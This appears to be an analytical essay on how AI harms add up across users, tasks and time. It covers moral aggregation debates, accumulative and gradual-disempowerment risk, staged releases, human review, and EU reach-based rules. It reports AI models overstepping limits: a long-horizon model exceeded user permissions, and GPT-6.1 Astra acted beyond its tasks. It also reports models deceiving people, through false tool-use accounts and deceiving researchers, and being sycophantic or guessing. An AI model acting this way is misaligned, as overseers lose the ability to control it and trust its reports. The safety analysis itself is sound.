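ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in March 2025. To keep the total constant from then on, the failure rate would have to fall by 58%. If each user also sent a third more messages, the rate would have to fall by 69%, and a 65% improvement would no longer be enough.

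Google's AI Overviews are a real case in which reach seems to have grown faster than accuracy improved.

Gaining users makes a system more harmful overall only if its added harm per user is above zero. If that figure is negative, more users increase the net benefit.

### Longer tasks and more authority

The last two rows of the table matter most for agents, because an agent with access to a person's accounts can do damage in more ways than a chatbot can. Longer tasks also raise the failure rate per task. If each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing harm and the risks are independent, about 1 in 100 tasks of 1,000 actions will go wrong. A developer who makes agents work ten times as long has to cut the risk of each action to a tenth to keep the same failure rate per task.

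OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models tended to stop when blocked, but this one often kept trying and sometimes went beyond what its users had allowed. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. In some cases each step looked acceptable but the sequence as a whole was a problem, so a failure rate per action would have missed it.

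OpenAI had restricted the model to limited, monitored use inside the company. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It had seen no serious problems in the several weeks since, although a few weeks of use by a small group can rule out only fairly common failures.

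OpenAI considers this a success for iterative deployment. The episode is good evidence that real use reveals faults that tests miss, but it supports only a very restricted kind of deployment. Although the model was one of the company's most capable, the damage was limited because OpenAI kept its reach small. OpenAI acknowledges that missed failures may have greater consequences as models take on longer and more complex tasks.

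Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve as fast as danger of this kind grows. If the harm per failure grows tenfold, the failure rate has to fall to a tenth to keep the total harm the same, and they argue that each such improvement is harder than the last. They compare it to darts, where hitting the innermost tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, while doing damage requires no aim. The comparison is only suggestive, because developers can sometimes remove a whole class of errors at once. For example, an agent without access to a bank account can't lose the money in it, however unreliable the agent is.

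Agents could also make reach depend much less on the number of human users. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon be running, which assumes that they use cheap models. If the estimate proved right, the most common agents would be among the less capable ones.

### When better models guess more

Only some failure rates fall as models improve, which weakens the limited-damage argument. GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing less often than the model before it, but it gave deceptive accounts of its tool use about three times as often.

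Tests of guessing show that a model's overall ability can be a poor guide to a particular fault. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models give a wrong answer to a factual question instead of saying they don't know. The firm published the results below in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). For comparison, the last column assumes that every model knows the answer to 80 out of every 100 questions.

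| Model | Share of unknown answers it guessed | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 11.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 10.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 0.8 |

All four are recent models from leading companies, yet the highest rate is about 15 times the lowest. The percentages exclude questions a model answers correctly, so one that gets more right can guess more often on the rest and still make fewer mistakes. But to give only 2.2 wrong answers per 100 questions while guessing at Astra's rate, a model would need to answer about 96 correctly.

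Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million factual questions a day and knows the answers to 80 million. At Astra's guessing rate, it gives 11.8 million wrong answers. Increasing its reach by half would add 5.9 million. Cutting its guessing to Gemini 4 Carbon's rate would remove 9.6 million without changing how many users it has or how much it knows.

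## Weighing many small harms against one catastrophe

Making a chatbot guess less often would spare millions of people a wrong answer, usually about something minor. But the engineers doing that work might otherwise have fixed a rarer and deadlier fault. Suppose they have time to fix either a fault that wastes an hour for each of a million people or one that causes a single death, but not both.

### Adding up hours and lives

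A million hours spent dealing with bad answers is about 114 years. If the person who dies would have lived another 50 healthy years, counting each wasted hour as an hour of lost life makes the wasted time more than twice as bad as the death. Health economists weight time by its quality, so a year with a condition that removes a tenth of someone's quality of life counts as a loss of 0.1 healthy years. If a wasted hour is a tenth as bad as losing an hour of life, the million hours come to 11.4 healthy years, and the death is more than four times as bad.

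If the person who dies loses 50 years of life, the two faults are equally bad when a wasted hour counts 44% as much as an hour of lost life. For an 80-year-old with eight healthy years left, the break-even weight is only 7%. Many people dislike this result because it makes an old person's death easier to outweigh. They could value every death equally, but they would still have to decide how bad a wasted hour is and whether a million small losses add up to anything comparable to a death.

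### A certain hour and a tiny risk of death

Now suppose the first fault wastes nobody's time but gives each of a million users a 1 in a million risk of death. The expected number of deaths is one, and if the risks are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one person dies. Rose's prevention paradox concerns small risks of this kind. An estimate should count them with the deaths, even though hardly any user would notice them.

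In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) uses small risks of death to argue that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Most people would accept that one death is better than five million people each running a 1 in a million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. Norcross thinks most people would also prefer those risks to five million day-long headaches. Someone who drives to a pharmacy for painkillers makes a similar choice, accepting a small risk of a fatal crash to relieve a headache. If both judgments are right, one death is better than five million headaches.

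The second judgment is weaker. A driver may reasonably accept a tiny risk of death to get rid of a headache, but somebody choosing for five million people knows that about five will die. Many people would choose five million headaches over five deaths.

### Whether small harms add up at all

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases the current to every victim by an amount too small to feel, but the thousand presses together leave the victims in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

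A harm can be real even if the person can't detect it, so a torturer may have harmed someone even if he seems to make no difference to anyone's pain. *Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) discusses a puzzle by Warren Quinn in which a man receives $10,000 each time he accepts a tiny increase in electric current. Norcross argues that at least some of the increases must make a real difference, because the man isn't screaming at the start but is screaming by the end.

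By the same reasoning, a thousand slightly flattering chatbot replies could do serious harm even if no single reply had a noticeable effect. But Parfit stipulated that the increases in current add up, and whether the effects of flattery do is still an open question.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the best-known case against adding up small harms across people. Equipment has fallen on a man named Jones in a television station's transmitter room, and he is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon argues that the station should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no individual viewer has a complaint as serious as his.

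Suppose a developer can stop a chatbot from encouraging one user's suicide only by taking it offline for 15 minutes while ten million people are using it. Together they would lose 2.5 million hours, or 285 years. On Scanlon's approach, the developer should take it offline however many people that interrupts.

*Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* replies that anyone who refuses to add up harms across people is implicitly refusing to care about more than one person at once. This objection is strongest when the harms are similar. If the developer compared people only one at a time, it would save one person from losing two legs rather than a million people from losing one leg each. Scanlon himself allowed numbers to count when the smaller harm is serious enough compared with the larger one.

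In a 1997 paper, Norcross argues that enough very small harms can outweigh a death. He addresses consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, and builds a chain of comparisons. It starts with the claims that one death is better than some large number of mutilations, and that those mutilations are better than a larger number of slightly less serious injuries. It continues through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If every comparison holds, one death is better than some vast number of headaches.

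Norcross considers two ways to resist this conclusion. The first is to deny one of the comparisons. Someone who denied the first comparison would have to say that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. The second is to deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next. One death could then be better than a million broken legs, which are better than ten billion headaches, which are better than one death, so someone forced to choose among the three would have no best option.

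In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) replies that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. One possible gap is that the chain of progressively milder injuries might never reach headaches. Each step could reduce the severity by less than the step before, just as adding 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never gets past 1.

Norcross also points out that people accept higher speed limits, which save many drivers a little time and kill a few. Chatbot developers face a similar choice with safety checks. A check that delayed every ChatGPT reply by one second would add about 160 years of waiting a day across all users, using the earlier estimate of 5.1 billion messages a day. If waiting is 1% as bad as losing the same amount of life, the check is worthwhile only if it saves at least about 12 people a year who would each have lived another 50 years. Someone who thinks that no number of one-second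 delays can outweigh a death would introduce the check even if it saved only one person.

Alex Voorhoeve takes a position between these two in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015). He argues that a smaller harm counts against a larger one only if a person could reasonably choose to avoid the smaller harm themselves rather than save a stranger from the larger one. You may spend your own money to avoid becoming paraplegic, even if the same money would save a stranger's life, but you may not do so to avoid a headache. He concludes that enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

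In a survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve cites, 64% gave this pair of answers. Another 31% thought neither harm could ever outweigh a death, and 4% thought both could. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve acknowledges that they were not typical even of philosophers.

Critics say his dividing line is designed to produce the answers he wants. They also object that the choice between two options can depend on a third. Suppose a developer can repair either a fault that causes a million headaches or one that causes a hundred sprained ankles. If headaches count against sprains, it should prevent the headaches. Now add a third fault that causes one broken leg. If sprains count against a broken leg but headaches don't, the developer should prevent the sprains instead. Voorhoeve defends his view against both objections, but a developer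 using it would have to list all the faults it could repair before ranking any two of them.

On Voorhoeve's view, a million lost hours would not outweigh one death, but they could still decide which of two minor faults to repair first. The view is harder to apply to tiny risks of death. If a 1 in a million risk of death counts as only a millionth of a claim to rescue, it is as irrelevant as a headache. The developer would then save one known person rather than fix a fault expected to kill five of its five million users. That seems wrong, because the five deaths are just as bad even if no one can know in advance who will die. A defender of Voorhoeve could avoid this result by basing the claims on the deaths themselves rather than on each user's risk beforehand.

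### When equal averages hide different dangers

A fault that kills 1,000 people every year causes the same expected number of deaths as a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 10 million, but the two dangers still differ in ways that matter.

| | Steady harm | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths in most years | About 1,000 | 0 |
| Deaths over a century | About 100,000 | 99% chance of none; 1% chance of at least 10 million |
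| Clean years needed to rule out a danger this likely | – | About 30,000 |

The last figure comes from the rule of three. It assumes the yearly chance stays the same for 30,000 years, so in practice nobody could confirm such a low chance by waiting.

If many small harms and one rare catastrophe have the same expected deaths, someone who cares only about that number should be indifferent between them. Someone who most wants nobody to die might prefer the rare catastrophe, since it will probably never happen. But 10 million deaths at once would also overwhelm hospitals and governments, causing further deaths that the 10 million doesn't include, so the catastrophe's expected harm would be greater.

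People can also learn from steady harm and reduce it. If 1,000 people die in the first year and deaths halve every year after that, the total stays below 2,000. Nobody can observe a similar improvement in the chance of a rare catastrophe, because there are usually no deaths whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000.

Some catastrophes would also make recovery impossible. If ten million people died, roughly 1 in 800 of the world's population, the survivors could rebuild and try to prevent a repeat. Extinction would kill about 800 times as many people and leave nobody to correct the mistake. A permanent dictatorship might kill fewer people than either, but its harm would continue because nobody could remove it. Counting only the deaths in the first year would miss most of what makes these outcomes bad. How much they matter also depends on the value of future lives, which philosophers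 disagree about.

The average harm may depend mostly on events nobody has yet seen. Suppose accidents that kill 1,000 people happen once a year, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident five times rarer, up to a maximum of 10 million deaths. The smallest accidents cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year. The largest happen only once in 625 years on average, but cause 16,000 of the 31,000 expected deaths a year. A ten-year record would probably contain no accident that killed 100,000 people or more, yet such accidents account for 90% of expected deaths.

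Uncertainty about the probability has a similar effect. If annual probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 seem equally plausible, the expected toll of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people is 3,700 deaths a year, and 90% of it comes from the highest estimate. Using only the middle estimate would give 1,000. The highest estimate's large share is a reason to take high estimates seriously, but it also makes the result very sensitive to a number that may be a guess.

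### How small harms might build into a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that many small harms can themselves lead to a catastrophe. She calls a risk "decisive" if a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, could cause extinction or permanent decline. A risk is "accumulative" if many smaller disruptions could weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which make little difference individually but together can change the climate irreversibly.

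Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that distrust each other can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

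Critics could object that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered from the worst of the disruption, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. The final shock in her example, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, might also cause a catastrophe even in a healthy society, which makes it hard to tell how much the earlier harms contributed.

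The theory also depends on a critical threshold beyond which society can't recover, but Kasirzadeh leaves setting it to other work. It might resemble the threshold for failures that spread between AI agents, which can keep multiplying once each failure causes at least one more on average. Nobody has measured that average for a whole society, so it's unknown whether the small harms of recent years have brought society close to the threshold.

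Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, is more specific about how harms could make each other worse. He breaks the argument into three claims:

1. AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than they would separately.
3. The combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

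The second claim depends mainly on society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens governments. Repeated emergencies could use up money and staff, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people might do little because they can protect themselves, and disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

A small drop in the share of deaths prevented can greatly increase the total. Suppose cyberattacks and disinformation would each cause 1,000 deaths a year without intervention, but governments and companies prevent 90% of them, leaving 200 deaths in total. If dealing with both at once reduces the share they prevent to 80%, the total doubles to 400. Someone who studied each danger separately and added the results would miss half the deaths.

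Bales claims only that this route to catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong, but acknowledges that harms can also limit one another, as when a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. His argument gives a good reason to look for interactions, but it doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. The third claim is the most speculative, because a society can suffer several serious problems at once for decades without losing its long-term potential.

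### Gradual disempowerment

A society could also lose control of its future without collapsing. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that citizens currently keep some influence over governments and companies because those institutions need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces people, that need disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies can use their growing wealth to push laws and public opinion towards further automation. Each step might look like an ordinary gain in efficiency.

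As with recommender systems, the harm doesn't require a malfunction. Kulveit and colleagues expect the process to be global and permanent, and they argue that it could happen even if each system followed its designers' intentions.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that the economic argument doesn't show that everyone would lose power. People who own shares and property would receive the income that AI produces, and governments could tax any income that went to AI systems. He finds it much easier to imagine a few rich and powerful people controlling everything. He also doubts that the leaders of the main countries and AI companies would let themselves lose control if honest AI advisers warned them. He guesses that all humans losing power even though the technical problem of controlling AI has been solved is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or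 a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

A defender could reply that formal ownership isn't the same as control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend them. This is a fair point about what could happen, but British monarchs lost their power partly through civil war and revolution, which people would almost certainly have noticed.

Davidson also thinks people could respond to gradual disempowerment as it emerges, since it would be slower and more visible than a takeover. Whether they could would depend on how much power they still had when they noticed. Voters are in a much stronger position to object while governments still need their taxes than they would be 20 years later.

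In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh for describing how harms reinforce each other while neglecting the forces that could slow them down. People organise against technologies that threaten them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so the same process is unlikely to happen everywhere at once.

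Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions feedback that can contain a crisis, but Jedlička is right that neither account explains in any detail why resistance would fail. Still, he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself provoke serious social conflict, perhaps before such systems exist.

### What early harm can reveal about catastrophe

Even if early AI systems can do only limited damage, the same may not be true of later ones. No AI system has caused 10 million deaths in the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If the yearly chance of such a catastrophe had stayed constant, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 53% a year, which was implausible even without the data. The chance has probably not stayed constant either, because newer systems can do things that older ones couldn't.

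A record of many small harms raises the probability of a catastrophe only if such harms are more common in worlds heading for catastrophe than in other worlds, and even then a catastrophe may remain unlikely. Suppose the starting estimate is 1%, and widespread small harms would appear in 90% of worlds heading for catastrophe and 60% of the others. Observing them raises the estimate to about 1.5%. If they were equally common in both, the estimate would stay at 1%.

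How much a small failure indicates about catastrophic risk also depends on the kind of harm. A chatbot giving the wrong opening date for a museum is almost no evidence of whether a later model could help someone build a biological weapon. An agent evading its restrictions is more informative, because the same behaviour in a more capable system could be much more dangerous. For accumulative risk, the most relevant evidence is whether each incident leaves institutions less able to deal with the next.

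Even that weakening may not cause visible failures at first. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the example of banks that gradually reduced their cash reserves before a financial crisis. While reserves were still high enough overall, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failures prompted stricter regulation. A regulator who tracked cash reserves instead of counting failed banks would have seen the reserves falling for years.

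## Choosing how to reduce the total

A developer can reduce the harm from a fault by making it rarer, exposing fewer people to it, repairing it sooner or protecting the people it would hurt most. Halving any one of the failure rate, the exposure or the time to repair would halve the total, and halving all three would reduce it to an eighth. The developer can also withhold the system, which prevents both the harm and any good the system would have done.

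### Making failures rarer

Lowering the failure rate works best for a known fault with a reliable test, because it protects every user and the developer doesn't have to work out who is vulnerable. OpenAI recently tried this by giving ChatGPT summaries of safety-relevant context. With GPT-5.5 Instant, "safe-response performance" improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm, while the quality of ordinary chats hardly changed.

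If that means the share of safe replies rose by 39%, the reduction in unsafe replies depends on the starting share. A rise from 50% to 69.5% would cut unsafe replies by 39%, but a rise from 70% to 97.3% would cut them by 91%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A mistaken summary could lead ChatGPT to treat a novelist's research as a plan for suicide.

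A safer model can also lose users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with people. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users 5% by year's end.

Users who leave may switch to a product that fails more often. Suppose a developer halves its failure rate from 10 to 5 per 100,000 messages, but a tenth of its users move to a rival with a rate of 20. The average rate across all these users falls to 6.5 instead of 5, so the change achieves 70% of the expected reduction.

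### Releasing to fewer people first

In a staged release, a developer gives the new version to a small random group, compares it with an equal group that keeps the old one, and widens the release if the new version does no worse. For rare failures, the number of messages needed in each group is about:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates. The 7.85 is for a test at the 5% level with 80% power, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the versions are equally good and detects a change from p₁ to p₂ 80% of the time. Detecting a rise from 10 to 15 failures per 100,000 messages takes about 780,000 messages in each group.

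A popular chatbot handles that many messages in a short time. The table uses the earlier estimate that ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users send 5.1 billion messages a day.

| Share of users in the first group | People | Time to detect a rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000 | Time to detect a rise from 1 to 2 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 120,000 | 1.5 days | 46 days |
| 0.1% | 1.2 million | 3.7 hours | 4.6 days |
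| 1% | 12 million | 22 minutes | 11 hours |

With the smallest group, a rise in the failure rate from 10 to 15 per 100,000 would cause about 39 extra failures in the day and a half before the test finished. Releasing the same version to everyone for that long would cause about 390,000 extra failures.

Real tests need more messages than this. If each affected user has five bad messages, the failures are no longer independent, and the developer needs about five times as many messages. False alarms increase the number even more. With the grader in the earlier example, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 sound messages, each group would need about 8.6 million messages.

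The main drawback of a staged release is delay. Suppose an update prevents 1,000 harms a day if it works, but adds 10,000 a day for three days if it is faulty and goes to everyone. A two-week staged release that catches every fault would avoid 30,000 harms if the update is faulty, but would allow 14,000 harms that the update would have prevented if it works. The staged release reduces expected harm only if more than about 32% of updates are faulty. If the trial stage lasts three days, that threshold falls to 9%.

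### Faults that a staged release misses

Staged release works best for failures that happen quickly and that the developer can recognise in a transcript. If a chatbot makes people lonelier only after six months of use, a two-week trial will not detect this. A developer could keep a random 1% of users on the old version for a year for comparison, but those people would miss any improvements.

Some people who are hurt never complain. Someone who takes a wrong dose may not connect the illness with the chatbot, so complaints could stay at zero in both groups. An automated grader might find the bad answer, but only if it has the correct dose to compare it with.

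Users may also like a fault, as they did in OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic update. Afterward, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an "alpha" phase before some launches, in which volunteers would give direct feedback.

Volunteers might have helped in April 2025, because ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the update that made it more flattering. But those who volunteer to criticise a chatbot are probably not the people flattery would harm most.

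### Finding and repairing faults after release

Quick repair works best when a fault is obvious and the developer controls every copy of the system. It can't undo a death, and it can introduce new problems. OpenAI took about a day to restore the older GPT-4o, partly to avoid doing so.

Developers first have to learn that something is wrong. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form for EU users. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl, collected 20 harmful replies from ChatGPT, including fictional suicide notes and very low-calorie diets, and reported each one separately. In two weeks they got one answer, which didn't identify the report it concerned.

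This was a small test with a single account, and OpenAI may have acted on reports without replying. But BBC's *I wanted ChatGPT to help me* describes a similar problem with a real complaint, which a mother made in July 2025 about messages her daughter had received. OpenAI's support team called the messages "absolutely unacceptable" and promised an urgent safety review, but four months later the family had not been told of any findings.

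Drug regulators have long relied on reports like these, because trials with a few thousand patients miss rare side effects. Many cases go unreported, so regulators can't calculate a rate from the reports and instead look for unusual proportions. Suppose 2% of reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 0.5% for other drugs. That fourfold difference is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the drug causes liver failure. A chatbot developer could compare complaints about a new version with complaints about older ones in the same way.

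Relying on user reports works best when the harm is otherwise rare. Doctors linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in 1961 partly because they had hardly ever seen such defects before. The harm from the painkiller Vioxx was harder to detect because heart attacks are common. Merck withdrew it in 2004, five years after launch, when a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it as among those on a placebo. Depression is common too, so user reports probably wouldn't reveal that a chatbot had made it 10% more common.

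Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, gather cases mainly from news coverage. Developers can use them to learn about failures that other developers have already had. But they can't calculate a failure rate from them, because the number of entries depends on what journalists choose to cover, and one dramatic case may get more attention than a thousand ordinary ones.

### The limits of human review

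Reading a sample of conversations can reveal harms that nobody reports. OpenAI's AI judges found faults in ChatGPT conversations, including some that users apparently could not notice. People still have to check the judges' work and handle the most serious cases.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. OpenAI has said that a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and can ban accounts. A ban may protect a potential victim, but the banned person can use another chatbot.

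If an automated system flagged 1 in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 5.1 billion daily messages, and each flag took five minutes to check, OpenAI would need about 5,300 people working eight-hour days to check them all. About ten people could check a random 1,000 flags a day, which is enough to estimate, to within 3 percentage points, what share of the flags were correct. A team that small could therefore measure the problem quite well but would be far too small to help most of the people who have it.

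Review also reduces users' privacy. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents and real prompts, that people read ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these conversations contain sensitive personal information. OpenAI plans to detect safety problems automatically and send only serious misuse and critical risks to human reviewers. It also plans to encrypt private conversations so that even the company can't access them. Encryption would protect users from leaks, but reviewers could no longer sample those conversations at random to find what the automated system had missed.

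### Protecting the people at most risk

When a few people suffer most of the harm, protecting them can reduce the total nearly as much as protecting everyone. In the earlier example with a million users, heavy users were a tenth of the users but accounted for 50,000 of the 50,180 days lost. Halving their failure rate would save 25,000 days a year, while halving everyone else's would save 90.

Aiming a safeguard at a high-risk group helps much less when the harm is spread out or the developer can't identify the people at risk. If the group suffers half of all harm, and the safeguard reaches 70% of the group and prevents 60% of the harm to those it reaches, total harm falls by only 21%.

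Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking were among the most vulnerable to constant validation, and that studies suggested they could make up 5% to 15% of the population. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 60 to 180 million people. Making the chatbot less flattering for everyone would probably be easier than identifying them all.

Age is easier to use, though people can lie about it. A version for teenagers protects them only if it works, and Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas when it tested the product (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Parents who trust the label may also supervise their children less.

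Some safeguards ask so little of users that they are worth trying even on weak evidence. After the four-week ChatGPT trial linked heavy use to worse outcomes, safety researchers at OpenAI suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that the company didn't adopt the idea until months later. The doubts about the study were reasonable, but a reminder takes a user a few seconds, and OpenAI could have tested it on a random group.

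### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

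These faults matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, and they may be hard to measure in a small release if the model hides what it has done.

Withholding the model probably deprived customers of fairly little. They could still use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched earlier that month, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November. Without failure rates for the withheld model, outsiders can't estimate how much harm the decision prevented.

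Suppose a month's use of a new model would be worth $100 million to customers, and a serious fault would cost $2 billion. If a month's extra work would remove the fault, delaying the release is worthwhile when the chance of the fault is above 5%. The case for delay is stronger when the harm would be irreversible, or when the developer plans to let people download the model, because it could never be recalled.

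Withholding a system is less attractive when people would use something worse instead. If a new medical chatbot makes 5 serious errors per million questions and the one it would replace makes 10, delaying the new one for 30 days at 10 million questions a day results in 1,500 extra errors.

### European rules based on reach

Companies don't always bear the cost of the harm their products do, which is one reason for governments to impose duties on them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines, places its strictest duties on services with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January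 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental wellbeing.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, 3.5 times the threshold for designation. But many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and it is unclear how far the duties that come with designation extend to ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Whether it does matters because flattery and emotional dependence arise mostly in ordinary conversations.

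OpenAI will also have to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. If that access covers chat, researchers could measure some of the failure rates they now have to guess. They can already request data from other designated companies, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

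Under the EU AI Act, reach is one of several criteria for classifying a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk". The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to this group, and require developers to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

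The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it was trained with less compute. One criterion is the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no threshold. Another is the model's impact on the EU market through its reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Reaching that figure doesn't by itself put a model in the systemic-risk group.

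These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025.

### Counting users or counting computation

A developer can estimate training computation before anyone uses the model, so a threshold based on it can cover a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, even if only 1,000 people have access. A threshold of 45 million monthly users takes effect only after millions of people have been exposed to a service's faults.

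But training computation is only a rough guide to capability, and it becomes less accurate as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train today could be matched with 10^25 next year and about 3 × 10^24 the year after, well below the EU threshold. Training computation also excludes the computation a model uses while answering, which can make it more capable.

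A threshold based on users covers cheap systems with wide reach, including recommender systems that need little computation to train. However, companies may count users differently, and a simple count gives a recipe app the same weight as a companion chatbot with as many users. These invented systems show what each approach would miss, assuming that the user threshold applied to every kind of AI service:

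| System | Training operations | Monthly users in the EU | Above 10^25 operations? | Above 45 million users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot in a popular app | 10^24 | 60 million | No | Yes |
| Research agent for a few laboratories | 10^26 | 5,000 | Yes | No |
| Chatbot that advises on drug doses | 10^24 | 5 million | No | No |

Using both thresholds would cover the first two systems but not the third. If each of the third system's 5 million users asked one question a month and 10 in every million answers led to serious harm, it would seriously harm 600 people a year. Lowering the user threshold to 5 million would cover it, but would also cover many services that do little harm. A rule for any system that gives medical advice would be better targeted, and it could apply before anyone used the system.
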